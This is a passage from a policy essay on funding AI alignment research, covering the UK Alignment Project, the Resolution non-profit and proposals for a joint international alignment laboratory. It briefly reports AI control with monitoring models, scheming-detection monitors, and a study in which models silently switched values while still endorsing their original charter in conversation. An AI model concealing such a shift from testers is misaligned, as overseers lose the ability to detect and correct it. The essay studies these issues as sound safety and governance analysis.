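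Experienced alignment researchers may also be scarcer than money. If so, a new fund would partly move the same people between employers and raise their pay. Recruiting mathematicians and economists who have never worked on AI would avoid this problem, and the British fund set out to do roughly this.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The other public backers were the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund also joined at the start.

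Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project* listing. AWS also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, so that academics could run experiments they could not normally afford. Unusually for a research fund, companies could receive venture capital from private backers.

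The fund supports work on two problems described on the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* page. The first is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The second is how to stop a system from carrying out such an action if it attempts one, for example by having another model check what it does. Many researchers call this AI control and treat it as a fallback in case alignment fails.

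Demand far exceeded the money available. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of those submitted. The funded projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

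After reviewing the first applications, Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, appealed for donors on Bluesky. He wrote that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. When the awards were announced in February 2026, new backers added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. They were OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

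Divided evenly among the 60 projects, £27 million comes to £450,000 each. At that rate, the extra £12 million paid for about 27 projects, and OpenAI's share for about 12. The institute had already paid to find and review these proposals, so the later donors didn't have to. This is a practical argument for joint funding, separate from the problem of free-riding. Ten small funds would each need their own reviewers, and applicants would have to write ten applications.

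### How the fund chooses projects

The institute's selection process, described in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, has three steps:

1. Applicants send in a short expression of interest. The institute's experts judge whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it.
2. Each shortlisted team works with one of these experts, whom the institute calls a research sponsor, for three or four weeks to improve the plan and the budget.
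3. A separate panel assesses the full proposals, and a selection board makes the decisions.

The sponsors do not sit on the panel, because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. An application must meet all five criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants.

None of the five criteria requires applicants to say, or reviewers to consider, whether the work could make models more powerful. This probably matters little for most projects, but a reviewer who looks only for innovation and practical use might give a very high score to the rare method that every developer adopts, even if it also makes models more powerful.

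Each funder can also score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to a grant. The Alignment Project is therefore closer to a shared application system than to a common pot. Joining is easy because a government or company keeps control of its money. Each backer can also pay for the projects it likes and leave the rest to others.

Some of the terms are better suited to short experiments than to long theoretical programmes. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, while the guideline for the fund as a whole was 6 to 24 months. It normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, which may be harder for a team of two to manage than for a university.

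### What the money has gone to

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, on the theory that a system with no aims has no reason to deceive anyone. Another component tracks the source and reliability of information on the web, which should help the model tell facts from opinions.

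The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to get self-interested people to behave well, such as auction rules that reward honest bidding. The team is studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what changes when the designer can decide what a participant remembers. A developer can make an AI system forget an earlier negotiation, which nobody can do to a person, and this may allow rules that would never work on people.

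Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well, and it is hard to predict which one a standard optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If that still holds for large models, developers might be able to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

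The Stanford project is also the one of the three most likely to advance capabilities. The institute's description includes a test of whether changing the model's architecture can improve performance and make training converge faster, which every developer wants. The research may well be worth funding anyway, because predictable training would be very valuable for safety, but a spillover criterion should catch proposals like this one. By contrast, another Stanford grant, described in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, pays for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. It is hard to see how anyone would use that to build a more capable system.

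### A first result

Papers from the fund have begun to appear. In September 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026), which credits the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tested a prominent method for giving models good values. Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour in every situation it will meet, so they need it to generalise from limited examples. Alignment midtraining is meant to help with this by training the model on many documents about the values it should have, after its first training on a mass of text and before its training as an assistant.

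Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. They gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and gave others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive was right. When the two later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time.

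The researchers then repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about it. The profit models' rate fell to 46%. In conversation, a charter model that had switched to profit still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a tester who only talked to it would have missed the change.

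Midtraining also did a poor job of teaching rules that the later examples never demonstrated. It raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one, which is a real improvement but not nearly enough to rely on.

The setting was artificial, and Baines and colleagues admit that companies may use midtraining differently than they did. They say more openness from the companies would help settle this. Even so, the paper is a good example of what a public fund can buy. It gives developers a reason not to rely too heavily on a popular method, and it is of little use to anyone who wants a more capable model. One paper is little evidence about the other grants, most of which were only months old when it came out.

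### The round that did not open

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. But by mid-August, applications were closed and the AI Security Institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to its page *The Alignment Project*. The institute expects to run further academic grant programmes, but it has not said that any of them will be a joint fund for alignment.

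The institute did not give a reason there. One plausible explanation is that the people who ran the fund had left. In June 2026 Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team helped found Resolution, an alignment research non-profit. The government was also moving the institute to a different department that summer, which may have contributed. Lack of demand is an unlikely cause, because the fund rejected more than 700 applications in its first round.

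A joint fund run by one institute can stop if a few people leave or a government changes its priorities, even if its other backers are still willing to pay. A coalition could reduce this risk by giving the fund a permanent secretariat and asking members to commit money for several years. It would be somewhat slower, though. The British institute went from launch to awards in under seven months without having to agree every step with other governments.

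### Is it an international coalition?

The AI Security Institute describes the backers as "an international coalition of governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropic funders". The list fits that description, but only three of the sixteen backers are AI safety institutes, those of Britain, Canada and Australia. The other seven members of the international Network of institutes are not on the list. The United States government is also absent, although American universities lead two of the three projects described above. In terms of the ten-state example, American researchers and the American public benefit from a fund to which their government gives nothing. American companies and charities do contribute, so the country as a whole is not free-riding.

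The announcements give amounts for only two backers, OpenAI and AWS, so it is hard to tell how much the governments contribute. It is also unclear whether the £27 million total includes AWS's computing credits. If it does, and AWS provides the full £5 million, the two American companies account for almost 40% of the total.

The separation from capability research is also weak, since it covers only budgets. Grantees own whatever they develop, and commercial firms can apply. The Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use the results, which it can pass on to others. This could help good alignment methods reach developers quickly, but it could do the same for any results that make models more capable.

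The Alignment Project shows that several governments and rival companies will pay into one scheme for alignment research, which the Network's 2024 pledges did not show. It is weaker evidence on whether governments can overcome free-riding, because nothing in its published terms makes one backer's payment depend on another's.

### Should frontier developers help to pay?

AI companies have a lot of money to put into alignment research. It is also arguably fair for them to contribute, because they create much of the risk and will profit from the solutions. If taxpayers paid for all of it, the companies would be the largest free-riders. Companies can also provide compute and access to models, which most governments can't. And a company that has helped to pay for a method may be more willing to use it, though there isn't any evidence for this yet.

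Critics worry about the fund's independence. City AM reported doubts about its heavy reliance on corporate partners at its launch, when Anthropic and AWS were the only large technology companies involved. A company could refuse to fund research that might embarrass it. Applicants also know who the backers are and may avoid awkward topics on their own. A company that supplies a fifth of the budget could badly damage the fund by leaving. For a company of OpenAI's size, £5.6 million is also a cheap way to associate itself with a government's safety work.

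OpenAI says that its grant does not influence which projects are selected and only increases the number of approved projects that the fund can afford. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the money, which partly separates the company from the researchers. This is some reassurance, but it covers only one donor. The fund's rules allow any backer to score applications by its own criteria and don't require anyone to publish the scores. There is also a possible conflict of interest among the advisers, because Bengio sits on the expert advisory board and the non-profit he founded won a grant. The institute says that it considers conflicts of interest when it reviews applications, and the board's stated role is to guide the fund's direction, not to choose grantees, but outsiders have to rely on the institute's account.

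The joint fund's record so far is mildly encouraging. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both back it, it supported research by Baines and colleagues that casts doubt on a method frontier developers may rely on. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund, which has closer ties to the industry, gave 11 grantees just over $5 million in one round. Its calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Some of this work overlaps with alignment (one grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming agents), but most of it concerns misuse and testing. This focus may reflect the companies' preferences or just a different mission.

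Company money seems worth taking if the companies have no say in how the fund spends it. A stricter fund would take the money only if it went into a common pot, was committed for several years, and gave the company no right to score applications. Companies that refused those terms would make their motives clearer. The risk of interference also depends on the topic. OpenAI has little reason to interfere with a theorem about game theory, but much more reason to care about a study of whether its own safety training works. Governments and charities could pay for that kind of study themselves.

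### A single donor with more money

Charitable funding has since overtaken the joint fund in scale. In July 2026 Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much compute it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation, the full grant is worth about £119 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and the guaranteed part alone is about three times the project's size.

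| | Alignment Project | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million | About £119 million, of which £81 million is guaranteed |
| Funders | 16 public and private backers | Coefficient Giving |
| Recipients | 60 outside projects | Its own staff, with a small budget for outside grants |
| Separation from capability research | By budget | By institution |

Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It could move quickly because only one donor and one recipient had to agree, and because a charity that values benefits to everyone has no reason to wait for others to pay. Alignment research therefore still gets money when states free-ride, but the philanthropists who care most may end up paying for it and choosing which research to fund.

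Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments, and to use AI systems to speed up both. It says it will do no large training runs and will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. In these respects it is more separate from capability research than the Alignment Project is. Its founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it. They say that if they find only obstacles to alignment, it will be easier to speak out from outside a company. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

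Researchers at a single large organisation like Resolution are more likely to share a blind spot than sixty separate teams are. Resolution also depends on one donor for all its money, though it hopes to add others. Its founders concede that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere, and they have already hired some from the British institute.

Resolution says that the grant puts rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the frontier companies. That is hard to check. When OpenAI announced its $7.5 million donation to outsiders, for instance, it did not say how much it spends on alignment internally. The donation is less than a twentieth of Resolution's grant, but it does not include that internal spending.

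Money alone may not get outside researchers access to the most capable models. Resolution expects that companies will sometimes hold these models back for long periods, and that they may refuse to share them with outside researchers who lack strong security. It gives this as one reason to build a large organisation, since many small ones could not afford the security. It warns that even then, a company may be unable to share a model if others also have a say in who gets access.

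## How would a joint international alignment laboratory work?

A joint laboratory would hire its own researchers, run its own compute and negotiate with developers for access to their models, whereas a joint fund pays researchers where they already work. The laboratory would cost governments far more and take longer to set up, but it could keep a copy of an unreleased model secure or run one experiment on thousands of chips, which sixty separate grantees can't do.

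### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four international bodies: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards, a partnership to widen access to frontier AI, and a laboratory called the AI Safety Project. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they had some knowledge of what the companies would be asked to share.

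The Project would bring leading researchers together with engineers, a lot of compute, and advanced models that developers supply by agreement. Ho and colleagues hope its standing and equipment would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. Its staff would study how to assess a model's reliability and dangerous capabilities, how to train risky behaviour out of it, and how to monitor and secure it in use. This research is broader than alignment because it includes preventing misuse, but it would stay separate from capability development because the Project would not build frontier models.

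The design borrows from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion reactor that a group of governments is building in southern France. Both belong to governments, but companies and non-profits could join the Project too. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to lead it at first, along with AI companies and civil society groups. They wanted broad membership later so that other countries would recognise and use the research. American leadership seems less likely now than it did in 2023, because the US centre's task list does not include alignment.

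The laboratory would publish its safety findings. Members could jointly own commercially valuable results or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join. But many of these results would make models more capable, so members would profit from the spillover that the laboratory is supposed to avoid. Early access to its safety tests, or places for members' own researchers, would be a better reward.

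Ho and colleagues admit that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and that the companies might refuse to share their models with it. They suggest remedies for both problems but don't claim to have solved either, and they leave open whether such a laboratory would be the best way to make AI systems safer.

### Designs that would build frontier models

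The phrase "CERN for AI" usually refers to something more ambitious. Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, now doubts whether the term is useful, because it covers such different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, he lists some of the choices that separate these plans, including whether the project would replace existing AI development or complement it.

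The International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a detailed proposal for such a laboratory. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) made the case for it and estimated its cost, and *Building CERN for AI* (early 2025) added an institutional design. The laboratory would do basic research on trustworthy AI, build large general-purpose models, develop applications such as cybersecurity tools, and work on hardware. It would reserve at least 25% of its spending on staff and compute for the basic research, because money might otherwise shift to projects with quicker results. That leaves up to 75% for the other work.

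This design deliberately combines alignment research with capability development. The proposal calls for Europe to have its own frontier models, for economic and security reasons as well as for safety. It also argues that working on large models gives researchers experience they could not get otherwise. Such a laboratory might do more alignment research than one devoted only to alignment, because it would be much bigger. A quarter of its proposed €31.5 billion budget is about €7.9 billion, though some of the basic research, such as work on better reasoning, would also advance capabilities.

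The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, an EU body in which public and private partners fund research together. The EU set up EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, as a Joint Undertaking within ten months of its proposal, while a treaty organisation like CERN takes years to set up. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could be founding members. The drawback for a coalition of safety institutes is that Japan or South Korea would be joining a European institution under European law.

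*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories as its precedent. Scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola, in these sealed facilities. The paper covers the proposed laboratory's governance, how to stop sensitive information leaking, and how to respond if advanced AI development creates a global security threat. It compares the laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

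That comparison suggests a laboratory that would develop very powerful systems, although the same containment rules would suit one that only studied systems built elsewhere. Another paper from the centre, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, raises the possibility of allowing very high-risk AI to be developed only inside an international joint laboratory, which would then be doing capability research.

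Several other proposals go the same way:

- Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would give one secure facility a monopoly on advanced AI development.
- Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a project that several governments sponsor and oversee, with a focus on democracies.
- The "Airbus for AI" in a brief published by Public AI (2025) would be a public-private frontier laboratory for countries other than the United States and China.
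- Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two rivals to back the world's best AI laboratory together.

| Design | Proposed by | Would it build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Ho and colleagues | No |
| CERN for AI | International Center for Future Generations | Yes |
| Joint international AI lab | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Probably |
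| MAGIC | Conjecture | Yes, and nobody else could |
| International AGI project | Forethought | Yes |
| Airbus for AI | Public AI | Yes |
| Joint US–China lab | Goldstein and Salib | Yes |

Of these plans, only the AI Safety Project keeps alignment research apart from capability research, and it is also the least detailed. Ho and colleagues specify no budget, staff numbers or voting rule for it. A government that wanted to build it would have to borrow those from the bigger plans or from CERN.

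### What would it cost?

Juijn and colleagues explain how they reached their cost estimate of €31.5 billion over three years, so it can be scaled down. They assume 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each, 470 megawatts of data centres to house them, and 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. The same unit costs could be applied to an alignment-only laboratory with, say, 10,000 superchips and 500 staff.

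| Cost over three years | CERN for AI | Alignment only (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, connections and buildings | €24.5 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | €0.8 billion |
| Energy and other running costs | €2.5 billion | €0.1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | €2.1 billion |

The smaller laboratory would cost about a fifteenth as much, which is still more than sixty times the Alignment Project's £27 million. The prices date from 2024, and nobody knows whether 10,000 superchips is the right number, but the comparison shows that most of the cost of a CERN for AI comes from competing at the frontier.

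Even the smaller laboratory could train a model that would have been at the frontier in 2023. Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, and the laboratory's 10,000 superchips would contain 20,000 of them. Its charter would have to forbid large training runs, because it would have enough chips to carry them out.

Governments unwilling to spend €2 billion could coordinate their funding instead. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) proposes aligning the investments of separate funders with the questions policymakers most need answered. This would require no building or chips, but it would not give researchers access to models.

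### Who would pay?

CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, and no state has to pay more than a quarter of the total. The formula is hard to dispute because governments already publish the figures. If the international Network of institutes used it without the United States, Britain's share would be around 11%. For the laboratory in the illustration, that is about €77 million a year, roughly what the British institute seems to spend in total. If the United States joined, it would account for almost half of the members' combined income, and the cap would shift much of its share to the other members.

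Members could instead pay in proportion to the AI compute they host, which would put more of the cost on the states where the risk originates. But this would give those states a reason to stay out, and their companies have the models. Equal shares would be simple but too expensive for Kenya. Voluntary pledges are the quickest to arrange, but the laboratory would have to plan a five-year research programme around money it might lose at the next election.

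The International Center for Future Generations recommends that members commit for at least seven years, as CERN requires. AI chips last about four years on average, so members would have to pay to replace the hardware at least once in that time.

The think tank also proposes raising private money. Companies could pay for particular programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property, and the laboratory could rent out its spare compute. An alignment laboratory should probably refuse both arrangements, though they make sense for an institution meant to strengthen European industry. Selling a share of the results would encourage research that companies can sell, and the most likely customers for thousands of idle chips are companies training AI models.

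### Who would vote?

The International Center for Future Generations proposes putting politicians in charge of the laboratory, with one representative from each member state. They would appoint the director and make the major strategic decisions, but stay out of daily management. Two independent boards of experts would advise them, one auditing whether the work still served the mission and the other overseeing how the laboratory scaled up and released its systems. Companies could advise but not vote. The think tank argues that AI is already political, so a board of supposedly neutral scientists would only push national influence behind the scenes. It admits that, with politicians in charge, states might favour projects that help their own industries.

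At CERN, each member has one vote. The think tank suggests weighting votes partly by contribution and requiring a supermajority for major decisions.

| Member | Share of budget | Vote if all are equal | Vote if half depends on budget share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| E | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

With equal votes, C, D and E can outvote the two members who pay 70% of the budget. If votes followed money alone, A could block everything. Under the compromise, A still has a veto if major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, because the other four members have only 65% between them. A small change to this threshold can matter more than the choice of weights. Lowering it to 60% would remove A's veto, though the other four would all have to agree to pass anything without A.

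The decision to start building frontier models should be harder to approve than any other. A laboratory that fell behind would be under constant pressure to train its own, and a board of politicians might be drawn to the idea. Requiring unanimity would protect the separation between alignment research and capability development, but it could also lock in a bad rule. The think tank proposes a more flexible plan that specifies in advance which events would trigger a change in how members govern the laboratory. It also calls for a procedure for suspending members' votes, restricting their access to sensitive technology, and expelling those that pass it on without permission.

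### Where would the compute come from?

Owning the chips gives the laboratory the most control, especially over who can see sensitive experiments. But it also ties up money in machines that become outdated quickly, and it requires a site with enough electricity. Juijn and colleagues warn against spreading the hardware across every member state to satisfy them all, because chips must exchange data at high speed during a large training run. They would allow at most five campuses. An alignment laboratory that mostly ran many small experiments could spread its chips more widely without losing much.

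Renting computing power is faster and makes it easier for the laboratory to change its plans. Juijn and colleagues object that it would make Europe dependent on foreign cloud companies. Some of the large cloud companies also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do, so an alignment laboratory might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses its provider.

A third possibility is to borrow time on public supercomputers. Juijn and colleagues dismiss these as too small for frontier training. In 2024 Europe's shared machines had about 32,000 AI chips, mostly of an older generation, and the planned upgrades would allow at most about 5,000 superchips at one site. That is too few to compete with OpenAI, but it is half of what the alignment-only laboratory in the illustration would have. The drawback is that the laboratory would have to share the machines with climate modellers and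 other users.

### How could it study companies' models without leaking them?

Developers store a model's parameters, or weights, in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Ho and colleagues point out that visiting researchers could steal the weights. They could also train an imitation on the model's answers or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. Companies have good commercial reasons to refuse these researchers access, and a leak could make dangerous capabilities available to many more people.

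The laboratory can reduce the risk by asking only for the access each project needs. Researchers can test a model's behaviour through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. Interpretability research needs the weights, but may not need the newest model, whose secrets are the most valuable. Ho and colleagues would also limit membership, keep projects from seeing each other's sensitive information, and review work internally so that it still gets some scientific scrutiny.

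| Access | What it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| API | Tests and attempts to break safeguards | Researchers can't see or change the model's internals |
| Older or openly released weights | Interpretability and training experiments | Results may not hold for newer models |
| Developer runs the laboratory's code | Experiments on current models | The developer sees the research first and can refuse |
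| Researchers visit the developer | Close work on current models | The developer decides who comes in and what they see |
| Laboratory keeps its own copy | Almost any experiment | The laboratory becomes a target for spies |

Keeping copies in house would require very strong security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of the problem. He says that a "Manhattan Project for AI" would need SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, to withstand a state with a serious AI project. Such a state could recruit insiders, tamper with hardware, or study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues. An international laboratory would be harder to protect than a national one because its staff would come from many countries, some with AI projects of their own.

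The International Center for Future Generations proposes two tiers of membership. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to sensitive projects, which dedicated teams would run in secure buildings. Partial members could join only the less sensitive work. The approach is practical, but it conflicts with Ho and colleagues' hope for broad membership, since states in the lower tier may not trust safety claims based on experiments they can't see.

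Developers might still cooperate, because a neutral laboratory would let them learn how their safeguards compare with those of rivals without showing those rivals their models. In the version of *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) on the Chatham House website, Elliot Jones suggests that one useful role for a CERN for AI would be to broker access to several companies' models, so that researchers could compare their safety in ways that no single company could.

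A broker can only pass on the access that companies agree to give. Jones notes that the leading developers' commitments to open their models to selected researchers are voluntary and may mean little without regulation. Governments can also interfere. The White House reportedly asked two companies to hold models back from British testers. An alignment laboratory should therefore get access terms in writing before buying computing hardware. Without them, a €2 billion laboratory would be well equipped but have only old models to study.

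### What would it publish?

Publishing everything is the simplest policy and the best for science, because outsiders can check the work and every developer can use it. Alignment results are most useful to whoever is building the most dangerous model, and that developer may well be in a country that hasn't joined. But some results are dual-use, meaning that people can also use them for harm. Attackers could use a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards to exploit the same weaknesses it helps defenders fix. A better training method may help every developer build its next model faster.

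Secrecy also has drawbacks. If the laboratory showed results only to its members, non-members could not use any fixes it found and would have reason to suspect it of working on capabilities. Scientists who cannot publish also find it harder to get their next job, so the best ones would want more money or would not come.

A middle course is to publish by default but have a small panel first check each paper for a developer's confidential information, details that would help an attacker, and a large gain in capability. The panel could delay papers about unfixed weaknesses until the developer had a chance to fix them. It would need a deadline of perhaps two months, because otherwise awkward findings would go unpublished. This wouldn't stop all harmful spillover, but it would stop more than companies' own publication decisions do, since a company that discovers a capability gain normally wants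 to use it.

The International Center for Future Generations also proposes a three-stage policy for releasing models. The laboratory would release early models openly, license riskier ones to approved companies, and offer the most dangerous only through its own controlled service. An alignment-only laboratory would be easier to administer in this respect, because it would have no frontier models of its own to release and so would need no such policy for them.

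### Who would work there?

Pay is the first obstacle. An average cost of €500,000 per person is far above normal public-sector rates, and civil servants elsewhere would notice. But a laboratory that paid normal rates could struggle to recruit, as EuroHPC did when a recruitment drive added only 21 people, bringing its staff to 36. EuroHPC blamed its lack of administrators and the scarcity of specialists. The think tank blames restrictive hiring conditions and nationality rules that EuroHPC chose for itself, and says that a new body under the same law could pay competitive salaries.

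The laboratory could be housed at a university, as Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022) proposed for a multilateral AI research institute with its own laboratory. A university would already have students, a reputation and the ability to sponsor visas, but it would usually also have academic pay scales and buildings open to the public.

Fixed terms might help with recruitment, because good researchers may accept them more readily than a permanent government job. The think tank borrows the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, where programme directors have a lot of freedom to hire teams and award grants. At the European laboratory, directors would have three months to refine and defend a plan, then five to seven years to carry it out. But people on fixed terms may leave just as they learn how the laboratory works.

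The laboratory may draw some of its staff away from companies' own safety teams. Ho and colleagues take this seriously because safety researchers who work near the engineers understand the systems better, and because a company with no safety experts of its own is worrying. Their main remedy is dual appointments, in which researchers keep their company jobs and also work for the Project or advise it.

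Dual appointments would make the leakage problem worse, though, because a researcher could see Google's unreleased model at the laboratory and then go back to work at OpenAI. The laboratory could limit such researchers to projects on open models or their own employer's models. It could also recruit mostly from outside the field, as the Alignment Project set out to do, though newcomers would need time to become useful. Automated research may ease the shortage of researchers somewhat, but someone would still have to decide which questions to study.

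### Is CERN the right comparison?

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, about five years after the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory. They wanted to stop scientists leaving for America and to bring a divided continent together. The effort succeeded, and CERN now has about two dozen members and a budget of well over a billion Swiss francs a year. Physicists from rival countries have collaborated there for decades. CERN shows that governments will jointly fund basic research for a long time, even when no one can promise results.

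The proposed CERN for AI would spend about €10.5 billion a year, seven or eight times CERN's budget. The alignment-only laboratory in the illustration would be closer to CERN in cost, spending €0.7 billion a year, or around half of CERN's budget.

Particle physics differs from AI in ways that made CERN easier to create. No company wanted to build a giant accelerator, so CERN didn't have to compete with industry for staff or research topics. Its founding treaty could rule out military work and require it to make its results available because discoveries about short-lived particles are not dangerous. An accelerator can also stay useful for decades. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and was still the most powerful in the world well over a decade later, while a computer chip of that age would be obsolete.

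The most important difference between CERN and a joint alignment laboratory is that CERN produces the particle collisions that physicists go there to study. An alignment laboratory that doesn't build frontier models has to study models owned by others, who can withdraw access. Building its own models would solve that problem, but the laboratory would then no longer be separate from capability development.

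CERN is a useful model for staffing. It has fewer than 3,000 staff, many of them engineers and technicians. More than 10,000 scientists use its facilities but remain employed by their universities, so Juijn and colleagues' statement that CERN employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists is misleading. An alignment laboratory could likewise have a small permanent staff to run the compute and security, and many more visiting researchers. It would then hire fewer people away from companies and universities, but it would have many more visitors to vet.

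### Would it lag behind the frontier?

If the laboratory took five years to set up, as CERN did, several generations of models would be released and replaced before it opened. Even if it opened quickly, it would have to wait for companies to share each new model, so it might publish studies of problems that developers had already fixed or that no longer mattered.

A joint laboratory should work on approaches that AI companies neglect rather than try to keep up with the companies' own research. Juijn and colleagues think that these companies mostly copy one another and choose the easiest approaches, which are unlikely to lead to trustworthy systems. They propose a European laboratory that would run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. Most of the programmes might fail, but one success could justify the rest.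 Research of this kind doesn't become outdated whenever a company releases a new model.

The reply is convincing for theory and new methods, but the laboratory would still need current models to confirm that a method works on them. It could start small, in rented offices with an API account, and add secure facilities later. This would avoid a five-year wait for the first result.

### What if developers ignore its results?

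The AI Safety Project would have no power over companies, so it could in theory solve alignment without changing how the industry works. For example, if the laboratory found a method that made models much more honest but added a month to training, no developer would have to use it. Ho and colleagues make a different institution responsible for setting standards and checking compliance.

The laboratory would have some indirect influence on companies by developing methods they could adopt. Once it had shown that a method works and what it costs, member governments could require it by law or in their own contracts, and companies would find it harder to say that nothing can be done. Researchers who return to companies after a few years would take the methods with them. The International Center for Future Generations similarly hopes that partners who help develop trustworthy AI will be more willing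 to adopt it.

This is probably enough for methods that place little burden on developers or improve their products, but it is much weaker for a method that takes an extra month. A company that expects its rivals to skip such a method has a strong reason to skip it too, and better research alone won't change that.

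## Does separation also require slowing capability development?

A joint fund or laboratory would speed up alignment research but leave developers free to build more capable systems at any pace. Whether alignment research could catch up without a slowdown in capability development depends on how much work remains and how much faster it would go with more funding. Both are unknown, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter most.

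### Doubling alignment or halving capabilities

As in the earlier example, the alignment field produces 1,000 units of work a year and frontier capabilities advance by 10,000. Suppose that a system capable of great harm is 30,000 units away, and that building it safely requires another 5,000 units of alignment work. Developers would reach the system in three years, but the alignment methods would take five.

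If funders double the field's output, the methods are ready in two and a half years, six months before the system. If developers halve their speed instead, the system arrives in six years, a year after the methods. On these assumptions the two policies either both succeed or both fail, because each doubles the alignment work done per unit of capability. Funding then looks like the better choice, since it does not delay the system.

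But doubling a budget may not double output, and slower capability progress may slow alignment research too.

| Assumption | Double alignment funding | Halve capability speed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment output rises in proportion to money | Methods ready 6 months early | 1 year early |
| Money can't hurry half of the alignment work | 9 months late | 1 year early |
| Half of the alignment work slows down with capabilities | 6 months early | 18 months late |

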